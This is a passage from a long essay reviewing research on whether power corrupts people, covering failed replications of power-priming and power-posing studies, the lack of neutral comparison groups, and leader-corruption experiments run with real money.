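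For any paper Stapel co-wrote, it is important to know who collected the data. The accepted manuscript of the hypocrisy paper doesn't identify who did. It also relies on another of his papers, Lammers and Stapel (2009), for the claim that powerful people care more about rules.

The hypocrisy paper seems to have stayed in the literature. Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, repeated a different experiment that Stapel had co-authored, and they cited the hypocrisy paper without marking it as retracted. This is weak evidence that its data are genuine, because a paper can also stay in the literature when nobody has proved anything against it. The committees' report is a better place to check, since it lists the papers that they judged fraudulent. The hypocrisy experiments deserve little weight, whoever collected the data, until an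 independent team repeats them with a neutral group and many more people.

### Golf, patience and stereotypes

The best documented replication failure concerns golf. In 2012 Pascal Burgmer and Birte Englich reported that people who recalled having power putted better than people who recalled an ordinary encounter, with an effect size of 0.71. An experiment with darts gave 0.73. Effects that large are rare in psychology, and the golf result's 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects the data don't rule out, ran from almost no effect (0.03) to a very large one (1.38).

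Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, repeated the golf experiment with 73 students. Those who had recalled power sank an average of 4.25 putts out of eight, compared with 4.05 in the control group. Because these students putted better than the German participants had, Cusack and colleagues doubled the distance and tested 70 more people. The gap was larger, at 2.31 putts against 1.71, but could still have been due to chance.

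They then ran two preregistered experiments online, where no experimenter could influence performance, and had people trace shapes with a cursor that moved in mirror image. Among 149 people who did the recall task, the two groups' scores differed by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Another 312 people did a word puzzle that hid words such as "boss" and "authority", which made no appreciable difference to their scores either.

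Across all four experiments, with 603 people, the effect was 0.09 (interval −0.07 to 0.22), which rules out an effect close to the original estimate. Adding the 82 people from the original experiments raises the estimate to 0.19, with an interval that barely excludes zero. That estimate is probably too high, since the original experiments might not have been published without a significant result.

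Cusack and colleagues' data also help to show whether the recall task failed to make people feel powerful or the feeling failed to improve their performance. In the first experiment, the task hardly worked, because students who wrote about having power felt barely more in charge of the remembered situation than the control group did. In the next two, people who wrote about power felt considerably more in charge, by 0.77 and 0.56 standard deviations, but performed no better. Cusack and colleagues also picked out the 40 people in the first experiment who had responded most strongly to the task in the intended direction. Among these people, the groups differed greatly in felt power, but the powerful group's advantage was less than half a putt, which could have been chance.

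Patience bears on corruption because an official who can wait for his pension has less reason to take a bribe. Joshi and Fast (2013), in *Power and reduced temporal discounting*, reported that power makes people more willing to wait for a larger reward. They found this when they compared people in high-power and low-power roles, and again when they used priming. People who felt powerful at work had also saved more over their lives, though such people tend to earn more too. They suggested that power strengthens people's connection with their future selves.

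Zhang and Smith disputed the finding in a 2018 commentary in the same journal. *Does Power Increase Self-Control?* (2017) reported that recalling power had no effect on self-control. Approach-inhibition theory suggests that power makes people take immediate rewards, while Joshi and Fast expected it to make them more patient. If theory could explain an effect in either direction, a significant result is weaker evidence than it looks.

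The remaining case is a 2009 study by Joris Lammers, Janka Stoker and Stapel, which separated social power (influence over others) from personal power (freedom from other people's influence). The distinction matters for rulers, who usually have both. With 113 participants, they found that the two kinds had opposite effects on stereotyping and similar effects on approach behaviour. Mayiwar and Lai repeated the experiment with 295 people. Those who recalled social power again stereotyped less than those who recalled personal power, but the effects were much smaller and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Neither kind of power had a detectable effect on approach behaviour.

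*Social and Personal Power*, a reply from the original side, argues that these results largely support the original findings. It says that the measure of stereotyping was unreliable, that Mayiwar and Lai had changed the instructions, and that the data are still compatible with medium-sized effects. The first point has some force, because unreliable measures do shrink effects. But the reply also counts it as a successful replication that the two kinds of power led to similar levels of approach behaviour, which would also happen if neither manipulation had any effect.

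None of these replications repeated an experiment on cheating, greed or hypocrisy, so the findings on misconduct have not been refuted. But those findings came from the same method, in the same years, with equally small samples, and nobody has explained why recalling power would corrupt people if it doesn't improve their golf putting.

### Power posing

The best-known replication failure in this literature concerns posture rather than memories. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap had 42 people hold two poses for a minute each. Some took expansive poses, sitting with their feet on a desk or leaning over it with their arms spread, and others sat or stood hunched with their limbs folded. The researchers reported that the expansive poses raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol, and made people feel more powerful and more willing to gamble. Cuddy's 2012 talk on the subject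 became one of the most watched TED talks online.

The gambling result was weak evidence for the claim. About 86 percent of the people in expansive poses accepted a bet, compared with 60 percent of those in hunched ones. With 42 participants, those percentages correspond to 19 of 22 people and 12 of 20, and the *p*-value falls just below or just above .05 depending on which standard test one runs.

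In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues tried a similar procedure on 200 people, with an experimenter who didn't know which poses each person had held. People in expansive poses again said they felt more powerful. Their hormones did not change, and they were no more willing to take risks or compete. Katie Garrison and two colleagues then ran a preregistered version with 305 people. Posing had no effect on gambling, and people who held expansive poses felt less powerful afterwards.

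In 2016 Carney posted a statement saying "I do not believe that 'power pose' effects are real." She wrote that the original team had checked the data during collection and then recruited more people, and that they had asked many questions about feelings of power and reported the ones that worked. Preregistration is meant to prevent both practices, which can lead honest researchers to publish an effect that isn't real.

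Cuddy still defends the finding that expansive postures make people feel more powerful. Ranehill's result supports her on that, and Garrison's does not. But even if she is right, feeling more powerful did not change what people did. Ranehill's participants behaved no differently, and neither did the golfers who remembered having been in charge.

### The missing neutral group

The power posing experiments also had no neutral pose, so even their original results could have come from hunching. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, found that most psychologists study power this way, without a neutral condition. Yap co-wrote both this review and the power posing paper.

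One review collected 399 studies from 153 articles that compared levels of power. Only 68 of the studies compared people with high power, people with low power and a neutral group. Another 74 compared a neutral group with only one of the other two, which was the high-power group in all but three studies. The remaining 257 compared high power with low power and had no neutral group, so they could not show which group had changed. The researchers who ran them still credited the difference to high power 52.5 percent of the time and to low power only 6.2 percent of the time.

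An invented example shows how leaving out a neutral group can mislead. Suppose people rate, from 1 to 9, how willing they would be to take more than their share. Those who have recalled having power average 5.0, and those who have recalled lacking it average 4.4. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect size is 0.4, and the paper reports that power makes people greedy. Now suppose a neutral group also averages 5.0. Recalling power then had no effect on the average, and the difference came from recalling powerlessness, which made people less willing than usual to take extra, perhaps because they remembered what happens to people who overreach.

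That would be a discovery about powerless people, but Acton made a different claim. If he meant that power makes an ordinary person worse, the example contradicts him. Someone who rises from real subordination would still become greedier, because they would lose the caution that came with it, and would end up about as greedy as everybody else.

The neutral group could equally have averaged 4.4, in which case the paper would have been right. Or it could have averaged 4.7, with each kind of power responsible for half the gap. Each half would be an effect of 0.2, and detecting an effect that size takes about four times as many people per group as detecting the whole gap. This helps explain why researchers leave out the neutral group. Comparing only the two extremes takes the fewest people to get a significant result, but it can't show how much of the gap each kind of power caused.

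The 2003 recall experiment did include a neutral group, which scored close to the powerless students. That could mean that recalling high power caused the difference between the powerful and powerless groups, or that the neutral group had partly recalled powerlessness too. Schaerer and colleagues cite a study that followed people over several days and found that they were more often in positions of low power than of high power. A student who writes about yesterday may well write about a lecture, a shift in a café or a landlord.

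Schaerer and colleagues used a different comparison group, people who described a working relationship in which neither side had power over the other. They recruited 900 people online, then another 900 from a different website for a preregistered replication. In each sample, some people described a relationship with a subordinate, some with a boss and some with an equal. Half of the people said how likely they would be to speak first in a meeting or on a call with the person they had described. The other half answered questions about whether they treated that kind of person as a means to an end.

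People who had described a boss were less inclined to speak first, as most theories predict. But they saw the other person as a means to an end just as much as people who had described a subordinate did. Schaerer and colleagues argue that unequal relationships usually exist because each side wants something from the other, as when an employer wants labour and an employee wants a salary.

If they are right, approach-inhibition theory wrongly predicts that only the powerful see others as a means to their own ends. Some of the coldness that Kipnis found in supervisors may also come from the inequality, and the workers might have been equally cold about the boss if asked. The boss's coldness matters more because he can act on it.

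The size of these samples counts in favour of the recall task, but the test was easy because the questions about speaking first concerned the person the participant had just described. Somebody who has written about her boss and then says she would let her boss speak first is reporting how she behaves at work. The original claim was that remembering power in one setting changes behaviour in an unrelated one, such as a hand of blackjack, and Schaerer and colleagues' question about meetings doesn't test that.

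### What the defenders' replies predict

Psychologists who use the recall task don't accept that the failed replications show it is worthless. In their most developed reply, a 2017 paper, Lammers and three colleagues, including Galinsky, argued that the task works only when people can easily recall a time they had power. A student who struggles to think of one may conclude that she rarely has power, so the task could leave her feeling less powerful than before. Replications would then fail in groups of people who have had little power.

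Lammers et al. report that ease of recall affected confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour, both when they measured ease and when they manipulated it. The manipulation is better evidence, because people who easily remember having power may have had more of it or have more forceful personalities, and either could explain their behaviour in an experiment.

The replies and the sceptics' explanations predict different things, so a large enough study could choose between them.

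| Why replications fail | What a new study with a neutral group would find |
|---|---|
| The memory has to come easily | People who find the memory easy to retrieve act differently from the neutral group; those who find it hard don't |
| Replicators changed the instructions or measured badly | The original wording and a reliable measure bring back a medium-sized effect |
| Participants have seen the task before | Newcomers show the effect and experienced participants don't |
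| Participants act as they think powerful people act | Answers to questionnaires change, but choices that cost money don't |
| A memory is too weak a form of power | Control over someone's money changes choices and a memory doesn't |
| There was never an effect | Recalling power makes no difference in any of these conditions |

Familiarity with the task doesn't seem to be what made the golf effect vanish. In Cusack and colleagues' online recall experiment, 14 percent of the people who finished said they knew the task well, but excluding them and anyone who guessed the hypothesis made no real difference to the result. Familiarity is still a problem for anyone running these studies online. Switching to the word puzzle didn't avoid this problem, because just as many people recognised it.

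*Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects* (Khademi, 2020) tested whether participants are playing a part, in an online experiment with 1,632 people. Some recalled having power and others got actual control over resources, and each group had its own neutral comparison. Only some participants were asked how powerful they felt before the risk measures, since such questions may reveal the study's purpose. Khademi measured their willingness to take risks by asking them about it and by giving them choices with money at stake. If people are acting out a role, the recall task should change what they say about themselves more than what they do with money, and the questions about power should strengthen this effect. If recalling power works the way Galinsky et al. thought, neither the type of measure nor the questions should matter much.

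Priming can fail to make people feel more powerful even when researchers follow the method carefully. Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell's *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports two preregistered studies in which priming did not change how powerful people felt. A defender could say that those participants found the memories hard to retrieve, and nobody could show otherwise without measuring how easily they recalled them. Lammers et al.'s explanation is therefore useful only if researchers state beforehand which participants should respond and by how much.

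Wei and Jiao found that people who feel powerful are bolder, but this is a correlation, so it doesn't settle whether feeling powerful changes behaviour. The recall task was meant to avoid that problem by making randomly chosen people feel powerful, but it has not reliably done so.

Even if Lammers et al. are right, their explanation makes the recall task less useful for studying people in office. The effect would depend on whether someone can easily recall a time when she was in charge, and people in office don't need to recall power they currently hold.

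## Whether power weakens the ability to see other points of view

The recall task that did not improve golf performance is also the basis for a much more important claim, that power makes people worse at seeing other people's points of view. Writers on power cite this finding more than any other to explain how power leads to mistreatment. Kellogg Insight's *Losing Touch*, a business school's summary of the research, concludes that people in power tend to dismiss or misunderstand the views of those who lack authority. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a 2023 review, treats the loss of empathy as an established effect of power.

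The idea that power weakens the ability to see other points of view is attractive because it doesn't assume that powerful people are wicked. A housing minister who can't imagine living on a small income might double rents without meaning any harm, and a civil servant could correct him by describing what happens to the tenants. If he can imagine it but doesn't care, the description won't help.

Perspective-taking means working out what another person sees, knows, thinks or feels. It is different from compassion, since confidence tricksters need to be very good at it even if they care nothing for their victims.

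### Foreheads, restaurants and faces

Adam Galinsky, Joe Magee, Ena Inesi and Deborah Gruenfeld published the main experiments in 2006. They used the recall task to make students feel powerful or powerless, then tested them in three different ways.

In one experiment, 57 students recalled either having power or lacking it, then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. They could draw it to read correctly from their own side, which made it backwards to anyone facing them, or the other way around. Of those who had recalled having power, 33 percent drew it to read from their own side, compared with 12 percent of those who had recalled lacking it. Only about a dozen students in total drew it that way, so the result depends on very few people.

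The psychologist Glen Hass used the same test in 1984 to study self-consciousness, and found that people more often drew the E so that others could read it when a camera was pointing at them. Students who have just recalled a time when someone had power over them may feel watched too. That would produce the 2006 result even if recalling power had no effect, and the study had no neutral group to rule this out.

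Another experiment tested whether people keep track of what others know. The 42 students read about a bad meal at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then emailed the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way of knowing. Students who had recalled having power were more likely to think the friend would detect the sarcasm. They averaged 3.74, against 4.84 for students who had recalled lacking power, on a scale where higher numbers meant the friend would take the message as sincere (an effect size of 0.77). The same pattern appeared in a companion experiment.

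Finally, students looked at photographs of faces and named the emotion each one showed. Those who had recalled having power made more mistakes than a neutral group. This was the only experiment to compare power with a neutral group, so it is the most relevant to Acton's claim. In the same research, people who generally felt more powerful also described themselves as less inclined to take other people's perspectives, though this is a correlation between two self-descriptions.

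These tests measure different skills. The forehead test shows which viewpoint people adopt when nobody has asked them to consider one, and *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* notes that it doesn't measure how accurately they read feelings. The restaurant test is more like a logic puzzle about who knows what. Naming emotions comes closest to what people mean by empathy, but a bully can do it too. None of the tests shows what people do with what they notice, and someone who draws the E to be readable from her own side may still care about other people.

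### What happened when others repeated them

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people. They mainly wanted to know whether psychology results change over the academic year, so they tested ten known effects at 20 American and Canadian universities and in an online sample. They had consulted Galinsky and Inesi about the design.

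The two groups gave almost the same answers, averaging 3.75 after recalling power and 3.80 after recalling a lack of it. The effect size was 0.03, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.10, which does not overlap with the original interval of 0.12 to 1.41. Only one of the samples produced a significant difference in the predicted direction, about as many as would be expected by chance.

The averages also suggest that the original difference came from the powerless group. Students who recalled having power scored 3.74 in 2006 and 3.75 ten years later, while those who recalled lacking power scored 4.84 and then 3.80. The original groups had about 20 students each, so the most likely explanation is that the powerless group happened to include some unusually careful readers.

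*Power and Perspective-Taking* (Galinsky, Rucker and Magee, 2016) is a two-page comment in the same journal. The obvious defence of the original result is that the essays never made anyone feel powerful, since participants wrote them in the middle of a half-hour session full of unrelated tasks. Ebersole and colleagues could check this only indirectly. People who wrote longer essays showed no larger effect (*p* = .53), but a long essay doesn't guarantee a strong feeling of power. The participants did take the session seriously enough to show a large Stroop effect, meaning they were slower to name the colour of a word when it spelled a different colour. But that takes less effort than writing an honest essay about power, so the defence remains possible, though it would apply to most studies that use the recall task on students.

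Many Labs 3 didn't include the forehead test. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated it in person and ran adapted versions online with American and British participants. The American online sample leaned in the predicted direction, but the other two did not. Overall, they reported an odds ratio of 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

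An odds ratio compares the odds of something happening in two groups, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. In 2006 the odds of drawing the E for oneself were about 3.6 times as high among the students who had recalled power. If 12 percent of powerless people draw it that way, an interval from 0.55 to 1.33 means that the true figure for powerful people could be anywhere from about 7 to 15 percent. The abstract doesn't specify which group comes first in the ratio. If the powerless group does, the range is about 9 to 20 percent.

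Both ranges exclude the original 33 percent, but they allow a smaller effect, such as an increase from 12 to 20 percent, which would be worth knowing about. They also allow the possibility that power makes people slightly more likely to draw the letter so that others can read it. So the poster is good evidence that the 2006 experiment exaggerated the effect, but it gives little reason to think there is no effect. Many Labs 3 had enough people take the restaurant test to support the stronger conclusion that writing the essays has a negligible effect, if any.

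No one seems to have tried to repeat the faces experiment. The entry *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists Many Labs 3 as the only attempt to repeat anything from the 2006 paper. The catalogue leaves out Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk's poster, so it may have missed others. Researchers still build on the original claim. *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, for example, uses the recall task partly on the grounds that such tasks can reduce perspective-taking.

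### Power over a real partner

Better evidence would come from people who have power over someone in the same room, as in the 2008 study of mixed-sex pairs of strangers. Powerful people in that study were worse at judging their partner's emotions. Gian Gonzaga, Keltner and Daniel Ward assigned the power, so neither priming nor a powerful personality can explain the result.

Another possible explanation is that powerful people's feelings are easier to read. People can judge a partner's feelings accurately only if the partner shows them, and someone with little power has good reason to hide annoyance or boredom. According to approach-inhibition theory, powerful people also show their moods more openly. So a boss may be worse at reading his assistant than she is at reading him only because his face shows more. Tests that use photographs avoid this problem because everyone judges the same faces.

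A year later, Marianne Schmid Mast, Klaus Jonas and Judith Hall reported the opposite result. In three studies, each with a different test of sensitivity to other people, people with high power judged others more accurately than people with low power did. In the first study, 76 people interacted from positions of high or low power. In the second, 134 people saw words connected with power, with powerlessness or with neither, and in the third, 96 people did the recall task or a control task.

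The third study used much the same method as the 2006 faces experiment but got a contradictory result. Differences in the control groups and tests might explain this. If the true effect is close to zero, small samples and publication bias could also have produced both results.

*Power and Social Information Processing* (Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese) describes a meta-analysis covering many kinds of power, including assigned roles, priming, rank in a company, social class and a dominant personality. Overall, power made no difference to how accurately people inferred what others were like or how they felt, though powerful people remembered more about others. People of higher social class were slightly better at these inferences, which does not fit well with the idea that privilege makes people oblivious.

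Pooling so many kinds of power can hide an effect. If power makes people less perceptive but perceptive people are more likely to be promoted, the two could cancel out. Schmid Mast and colleagues consider the second possibility plausible, citing studies in which people higher up an organisation were better at reading others, and another in which extraverts who recognised emotions well were more likely to emerge as leaders. Employees with power were therefore probably better than average at reading others before they gained it. Experiments that assign power avoid this problem, but their results contradict one another.

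Status may matter more than power. Schmid Mast and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Steven Blader and others, which found that people with high status took other people's perspectives more than people with high power did. On this view, a retired surgeon would do better than an official who approves building permits. A plausible reason is that the surgeon has to notice what people think of him to keep his standing, while the official keeps her authority even if people dislike her. The difference between status and power could also explain some of the disagreement between studies, since an experimenter who appoints a "leader" may be giving that person respect as well as control.

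### A hand squeezing a ball

*Power changes how the brain responds to others*, a 2014 paper by Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi, seemed to offer physical evidence that power makes people less responsive to others. When people watch someone else move, the parts of their brain that control the same movement become more active, which psychologists call motor resonance. While participants watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball, the researchers stimulated their brains with magnetic pulses and measured how strongly the motor system responded. It responded less in people who had written about having power than in those who had written about lacking it.

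The study used the usual essay to give participants a sense of power, so its result depends on priming as much as the forehead test does. It also had a neutral group, but *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that this group didn't differ significantly from either of the others. So it isn't clear which of the two essays changed the response.

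Keltner, who wasn't involved in the study, told National Public Radio that the findings meant "power diminishes all varieties of empathy". However, participants watched a hand squeezing a ball, not a person suffering. A weaker motor response might go with less empathy, but the study didn't test whether participants understood or cared about anyone.

Later work on the motor response is mixed. *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram*, which Obhi co-wrote, found differences between people with high and low standing on the app and presented them as support for the earlier result. The study didn't measure a second muscle for comparison, so it couldn't establish that the response mirrored the particular movement on the screen. The groups were also small, with 12 women among the "leaders" and 9 among the "followers".

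*Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements* (Farmer, Carr and colleagues, 2016) reports five behavioural experiments. People press a key more slowly with one finger if they can see someone else moving a different finger, and the size of the delay shows how strongly they tend to copy. Neither status nor power changed the delay. One experiment used a writing task to make people feel powerful or powerless, and another gave them power in a card game. Statistical tests comparing the evidence for an effect with the evidence for no effect favoured no effect every time. Two teams ran the experiments separately before combining them, which makes it less likely that a single laboratory's habits explain the result. Copying a finger movement isn't the same as motor resonance, but if power damped the brain's response to other people's movements, it might have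 shortened the delay.

Seeing someone in pain is a better test, because it gives the observer a feeling to share. *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain* found that priming people with power did not directly lower their brain's response to seeing others hurt. Obhi's own laboratory later ran a double-blind version of the recall task and showed people pictures of hands in pain or not in pain. The early brain response to pain was the same in both groups. A later response, which the researchers link to evaluating what one has seen, was stronger for painful pictures only among people who had recalled having power. In contrast, *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain* (Luo and Schnall, 2023) reported that powerful participants were less empathetic across five studies, and that the effect depended on personality. It is hard to know how much weight to give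 this result, because it comes from a conference abstract without sample sizes or effect sizes.

### Unable or unwilling

Kellogg Insight described the 2006 findings as a reduced "ability" to understand how others see, think and feel, but the original paper had claimed only a reduced "tendency". The difference matters because people can lose interest in understanding others without losing the ability to do it. According to *Being richer makes us worse people, study says* (2014), a report in the University of Toronto student newspaper The Varsity, Inzlicht, who helped run the rubber-ball study, believes that everyone has the mental equipment for empathy and that using it depends on motivation.

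If power damaged the ability to see other points of view, powerful people would do badly even when they had a reason to pay attention. Several findings suggest otherwise. Schmid Mast and colleagues cite an experiment in which people whose power was illegitimate recognised anger faster than people whose power was legitimate. Someone who might lose his position looks out for anger because an angry subordinate threatens him. Schmid Mast and colleagues also cite work by Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park in which powerful participants adjusted how much attention they paid to other people. In a related paper, Overbeck and Park found that powerful people stereotyped less when their goals required them to attend to individuals.

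People's beliefs about what power is for may also affect how accurately they judge others. In the fourth study of the 2009 paper, 157 people took on an empathic, egoistic or neutral leadership style, and the empathic group judged others more accurately than the egoistic group. Schmid Mast and colleagues relate this to the distinction between seeing power as a responsibility and as an opportunity. Because the study varied leadership style and not power, it shows that attitude affects accuracy but leaves open whether power changes attitude.

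The clearest sign that the problem is motivation comes from a study by Gerben van Kleef, Keltner and others, in which pairs of strangers told each other about experiences that had hurt them. Listeners with a stronger sense of power felt less distress and less compassion, but they weren't worse at recognising what the speaker felt. The researchers thought these listeners were less interested in getting to know the other person. The study measured the sense of power instead of assigning it, so the same listeners might have responded the same way without it.

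Powerful people may also misjudge others in ways that tests of emotion reading don't detect. Schmid Mast and colleagues report that powerful people rely more on stereotypes and, like Kipnis's supervisors, rate others more negatively (a correlation of 0.29 in one meta-analysis). A manager might recognise that an employee is upset but explain it with a stereotype. Powerful people also tend to assume that others resemble them. In one experiment, dishonest people who had been thinking about power were more inclined to see dishonesty in others, so a corrupt official might assume that honest colleagues are corrupt too. Powerful people are less grateful for favours because they suspect the motive, and they may often be right, since people do flatter those who control their pay.

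Lack of motive is at least as serious a problem as lack of ability. A supervisor who can't tell that his staff are exhausted will overwork them, but he might stop if somebody told him. A supervisor who notices, and remembers who has a sick child and who is behind on the rent, knows whom he can push. The meta-analysis found that powerful people remember more about others, and Schmid Mast and colleagues suggest that they may store the information because it is useful for their goals, which could help or harm the people concerned.

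## Whether real and lasting power corrupts

A supervisor can exploit what he knows about his staff because he controls their pay and shifts, but writing an essay about power gives a student no such control. Sturm and Antonakis therefore recommend the dictator game, with enough money at stake to matter, because it gives people real control over others and assigns that control at random.

### Paying leaders to take from their followers

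Antonakis had already helped to run such an experiment. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly chose 162 as leaders. The followers sat in the same room, but nobody knew who had which leader. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190, with 100 points worth $5.60. The leader could accept this, give herself and each follower 210, or take an extra 50 points, which reduced her followers' combined total by 60.

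The researchers varied power in two ways. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some leaders had only those three options, while others had a fourth, which gave the leader an extra 150 points and cost the followers 180. Every selfish choice therefore took more from the followers than it gave the leader, always in the same proportion.

*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) reports a second experiment with the same design and 149 leaders. The table gives the share of leaders who took one of the selfish options.

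| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Both teams found that leaders with more options behaved more selfishly, but only the first found the same for leaders with more followers. Each experiment had about 40 people per group, so a modest true effect of extra followers, perhaps ten percentage points, would fit both sets of results. The effect of extra options is better supported, but it was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues put back 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to protect their anonymity.

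Leaders were chosen at random, so the selection view can't explain these results. The results are also evidence about Acton's second claim, that more power brings more corruption, which few other experiments test.

### A changed person or a bigger temptation

Bendahan and colleagues explain their result with a simple equation for how much a leader benefits from taking an amount *x*:

U = L + l·x − θ(p)·max(x − n, 0)

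Here L is the leader's starting pay, l is her gain from each unit she takes, and n is the most the group considers acceptable to take. The last term is her discomfort from taking more than n, and θ(p) is the discomfort from each extra unit. They assume that θ falls as her power, p, rises. She breaks the norm only if l is greater than θ(p), so a leader who follows the norm with a little power may break it with more.

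This is a version of the change view, because power alters how bad wrongdoing feels. But the experiments didn't measure θ, and the results could have been the same if θ had never changed. Suppose that taking from her followers makes a leader feel a fixed amount of guilt, equivalent to losing $5, however much she takes. She will refuse to do it for $2.80, the payoff from the smaller selfish option, but agree to do it for $8.40, the payoff from the larger one. Her values are the same in both cases, but only the larger payoff outweighs her guilt.

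In the second experiment, 25 percent of leaders with three options took the smaller selfish option. Among those with four, 29 percent took the smaller one and another 22 percent took the larger. Most of the increase in selfish choices came from leaders taking the larger option, and there is little sign that having that option made leaders more willing to take the smaller one.

Extra followers also changed the choice itself. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each. Bendahan and colleagues point out that leaders with more followers may have felt they were doing less harm to each one, which was true. They compare this to taking public money, where each taxpayer loses very little.

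They also suggest a better test. Researchers could keep a leader's choices about one follower the same, then give her more followers and more options elsewhere. If she then treated the first follower worse, neither a larger reward nor a smaller harm could explain it.

Giurge and colleagues looked more directly for a change in the leaders. After telling the leaders about their power, but before the leaders divided the money, the researchers gave them a standard test of moral reasoning. The test presented three dilemmas, including whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose, and scored how far people relied on principles of justice and general welfare rather than self-interest or convention. Leaders with three followers scored about half a standard deviation lower than leaders with one. Because the dilemmas were unrelated to the game, this is the kind of evidence needed to support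 the change view.

But the two parts of the finding don't fit together well. Having more followers lowered the leaders' reasoning scores without making them take more money, while having more options made them take more money without changing their scores. Leaders with three followers also tended to be in larger sessions, which could have affected their answers.

### What leaders said and what they did

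In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues had 168 leaders make fifteen decisions in three stages of five. To see whether people would break a standard they had endorsed, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do before choosing the leaders. About 81 percent chose the default, in which the leader earned a little more than the follower, 16 percent chose equal pay, and 3 percent chose the selfish option. The researchers announced these results to everybody before the game.

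All leaders began with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 of them received two more followers, and in the third they also received a more lucrative selfish option. The other 96 kept their original power throughout. Leaders earned $59 on average and $98 at most, which were substantial stakes for a student experiment.

Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 percent to 25 and then 39 percent. Among those who didn't, it stayed at about 14 percent. Gaining followers made only a borderline difference (*p* = .06), and most of the rise came with the lucrative option.

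Leaders whose power stayed the same made fifteen decisions with nobody to stop them, and they were no more selfish at the end than at the start. Bendahan and colleagues had thought that corruption might develop gradually. In this study, leaders got worse when they gained power and not merely because they kept it, though a single session can't show what ten years would do.

Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option. Among those who gained power, 81 percent chose it at least once in the last two stages, as did 53 percent of those who gained none. This difference is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. However, more than half of the least powerful leaders also broke their own standard, so much of the gap between what leaders said and what they did appeared as soon as they had any control over someone else's money.

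The standard may have been less clear by the end. The poll showed people three options, apparently the ones for a leader with a single follower. A leader who later took 50 points when that meant each of three people lost 20 may have thought this was a different case. That excuse doesn't work for the most lucrative option, which left each follower with 10 points and the leader with 250.

### Honest leaders and testosterone

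This experiment is also one of the better tests of the character view, because the researchers measured the students' personalities weeks before anyone had power. Students who rated themselves as more honest chose the selfish option less often in the first stage. But honesty had no detectable effect on how much worse leaders behaved once they gained power. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that honesty "did not shield leaders from corruption".

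That is a little too strong, since 72 people are too few to measure such a difference precisely. The published estimates are compatible with power affecting a leader one standard deviation more honest than average about 30 percent less than an average leader, or about 50 percent more. They fit much less well with the idea that power makes honest people better, which would require the effect to reverse. In the points game that DeCelles and colleagues ran, students with a strong moral identity took less when they felt powerful, whereas honest students took more in this study, which gave them real control and put more money at stake. The two studies measured different traits, but this one is better evidence of what power over others does.

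The researchers also measured testosterone in saliva. Gaining power increased selfish behaviour among leaders with both high and low testosterone, but the increase was more than twice as large in the high-testosterone group. The researchers had predicted this because they thought testosterone makes people more interested in rewards and less responsive to other people's feelings.

There are good reasons not to rely on this result. The researchers measured testosterone but didn't change it, so something correlated with it could be responsible. The men had more than five times as much as the women on average, so a "low" score was below a typical woman's and a "high" one above a typical man's. Bendahan and colleagues allowed for sex and checked whether power affected men and women differently, but a sample this size can't cleanly separate the effects of sex and testosterone. The result was also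 only moderately significant (*p* of about .02). Even if it is right, choosing leaders with low testosterone would not remove the problem, because power made people with low testosterone more selfish too.

### Ten days at work

The students in these experiments were about 21 and had led nobody before. Foulk, Lanaj and colleagues (2018), in *Heavy is the head that wears the crown*, studied people who already had power, surveying managers on ten consecutive workdays. The 108 managers came from a variety of industries. On half of the days they did an exercise designed to make them feel powerful, and on the other days they did a neutral one (Foulk, *Being the boss is not always good*). A university press release, *Abusing power hurts leaders, too* (2017), gives the numbers as 116 leaders and three weeks, perhaps because it counts people or days that the researchers later left out.

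Managers reported treating their colleagues more abusively on days when they did the power exercise. They also reported more rudeness from other people, which Foulk attributes to powerful people expecting others to make more effort to please them. In the evening they found it harder to relax and felt their needs at work were less satisfied.

The experiment compared the same managers on different days, so neither ambition nor a domineering personality can explain the difference. The managers had also gotten their jobs in the ordinary way, so unlike most experiments, this one studied the people who actually end up in charge.

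But the exercise changed how powerful the managers felt, not how much power they had, since they controlled the same people's pay and tasks on all ten days. So the study tests the part of the change view that blames the feeling of power, and it shares the weaknesses of other experiments that rely on feelings. The managers reported their own abuse, and nobody asked their staff. A manager who has just been thinking about his authority may report a sharp remark he would otherwise have forgotten.

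Agreeable managers were less affected, which gives some support to the character view. Foulk also suggested that the effect might correct itself, because a manager who goes home feeling bad about his behaviour might return the next day feeling less powerful and behave better. If so, the daily effect would not make managers steadily more abusive over their careers. He had not yet tested this, and a ten-day study is too short to settle it.

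### Italian mayors and their contractors

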